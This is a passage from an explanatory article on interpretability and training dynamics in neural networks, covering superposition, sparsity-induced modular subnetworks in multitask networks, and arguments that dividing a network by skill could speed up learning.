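One explanation for overlap is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons. Two neurons can represent two features without interference if the features' directions are at right angles. Three features have to overlap. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, for instance, activating one feature also produces a signal of −0.5 along each of the others. When the features rarely occur together, the network may perform better with this interference than with one feature left out. Removing a neuron then damages several features at once. Superposition is overlap in the network's activity, but skills can also interfere during training when they outnumber the available weights, as they do in the Geometry model.

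Superposition may not be needed to explain the parity results, because those networks had only eight tasks to learn. Michaud and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary training favors keeping each mechanism in its own neurons. A skill spread over 50 neurons lowers the loss as much as one confined to five, if both give the same answers.

### Sparsity during training

If overlap arises because nothing discourages it, a penalty on connections should reduce it. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested this in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* while networks learned several tasks together. The networks received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and computed the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and no built-in division between the tasks. The main penalty was on the absolute values of the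 weights, which works like the group lasso with every weight as its own group.

After training, the researchers zeroed each of the network's 194,700 weights in turn and measured how much each answer changed. For each task, they selected the most important quarter of the weights in each layer, leaving out any whose removal had almost no effect. They then set all the other weights to zero and tested the resulting subnetwork on all five tasks.

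Across 30 training runs, the subnetworks kept much of the full network's accuracy on their own tasks and did worse on the others. The same pattern appeared with logical operations, pairs of digit images and, in 23 runs, a small transformer. Without the penalty, the subnetworks contained about a quarter of the weights and kept less of the accuracy on their own tasks. A fairly strong penalty made them much smaller, while their accuracy on their own tasks stayed close to the full network's.

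Shi and colleagues measured specialisation with a score M, which is 0 if every selected weight is equally important to all five tasks and 1 if each weight matters to only one. A weight that is equally important to two tasks and irrelevant to the other three contributes 0.375. The table gives the median for the third hidden layer at the end of training.

| Strength of the penalty | M |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
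| 1 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

The first layer remained much less specialised, so even these networks had shared parts. This makes sense if several tasks need the same early processing of the input.

If each task selected a quarter of the weights at random, all equally important, M would be about 0.51. The networks trained without a penalty therefore shared weights more than they would by chance. But M would be about 0.88 if each task selected only 5 per cent at random, so some of the increase under strong penalties may come from selecting fewer weights.

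The accuracy figures are also easy to overestimate, because Shi and colleagues counted correct bits rather than whole answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent. If the full network gets 78 per cent of bits right, a subnetwork performing at chance still has 64 per cent of the full network's accuracy. The five tasks also had separate sets of outputs, which encourages specialisation in the later layers, whereas a language model uses the same outputs for every skill.

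The researchers could also recombine the subnetworks without retraining, which is a stronger sign that the subnetworks were useful units. To compute a(a + b), they passed the addition subnetwork's output and the value of a to the multiplication subnetwork. With penalties of 5 and 10, the result was on average at least as accurate as the full network's answer. Recombination also worked without a penalty, but the subnetworks were much larger.

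Specialised weights did not make the tasks independent during training, because emphasising one task could still help or harm the others. In another experiment with a penalty, Shi and colleagues multiplied the loss on one task by five, which has the same effect on its average gradient as making it five times as frequent. Emphasising multiplication in this way improved the final accuracy on all five tasks, whereas emphasising a² improved accuracy on that task but reduced the average accuracy on the others. They did not measure learning times.

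Sparse training can also produce small mechanisms in language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. The researchers used pruning to find the circuits needed for simple choices between two continuations. One circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections and performed its task almost perfectly. However, two circuits of this size could still share nodes, so small circuits are not necessarily separate.

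### How separate parts could speed up learning

Liu and colleagues argue that dividing a network by skill could make it learn faster. Their argument uses the Domino model, in which the network learns skills one at a time. Suppose it has d weights and n skills, and learning a skill means moving the weights a distance of 1 in the right direction. SignGD moves every weight by η, so each step covers a distance of η√d. A skill takes 1/(η√d) steps, and learning all of them takes

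T_shared = n / (η√d)

If each skill instead has its own d/n weights, a step covers only η√(d/n) for each skill, but the network learns all the skills at once. The total time is

T_separate = 1 / (η√(d/n)) = √n / (η√d)

For a fixed number of weights, the time to learn all n skills grows in proportion to √n in the divided network and to n in the shared one. With 10,000 weights, 100 skills and η = 0.001, the divided network takes 100 steps in total, and the shared network takes 1,000, or 10 per skill.

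The divided network takes ten times as long to learn the most common skill, because it can no longer use all its weights for that skill first. In simulations of the Geometry model with 1,000 skills, Liu and colleagues found that divided networks therefore had a higher loss early in training, but they had a lower loss later. This later advantage disappeared when there were enough weights for the shared network to learn nearly all the skills.

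The argument depends on several assumptions:

- the optimiser behaves like SignGD, and no updates go to waste
- frequencies fall so steeply that a shared network learns strictly one skill at a time
- every skill requires the same distance of movement, even with only d/n weights available
- no skill has prerequisites, and someone knows how to divide the network before training starts.

Dividing the weights would bring no such gain in the Geometry model with plain gradient descent, because the model already learns skills in parallel when their directions are at right angles. Liu and colleagues stress the last assumption, since nobody knows how to break a task such as language modelling into its skills.

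An experiment that split a network between two tasks gives some support. The network had to output x² and y² for inputs x and y, where y was zero in 99 per cent of the examples. When one network learned both, y² took at least about twice as long to learn as x² for almost all of 100 random seeds. When the network was split into two unconnected halves, they took about equally long for most seeds. But an experiment with only two skills cannot show that learning time grows as √n.

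### Overlap and the order of learning

Networks can learn frequent skills first even if those skills occupy overlapping parts of the network. In the Geometry model, plain gradient descent learns skills in order of frequency even if every skill involves every weight, as long as the skills' directions are at right angles to each other. SignGD follows that order only when skills share weights, so with SignGD, a network whose skills occupy completely separate parts could depart further from the order than one whose skills overlap.

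If two unrelated skills use the same neurons, researchers can't find one by its location alone, and they have to check whether removing it has damaged anything else.
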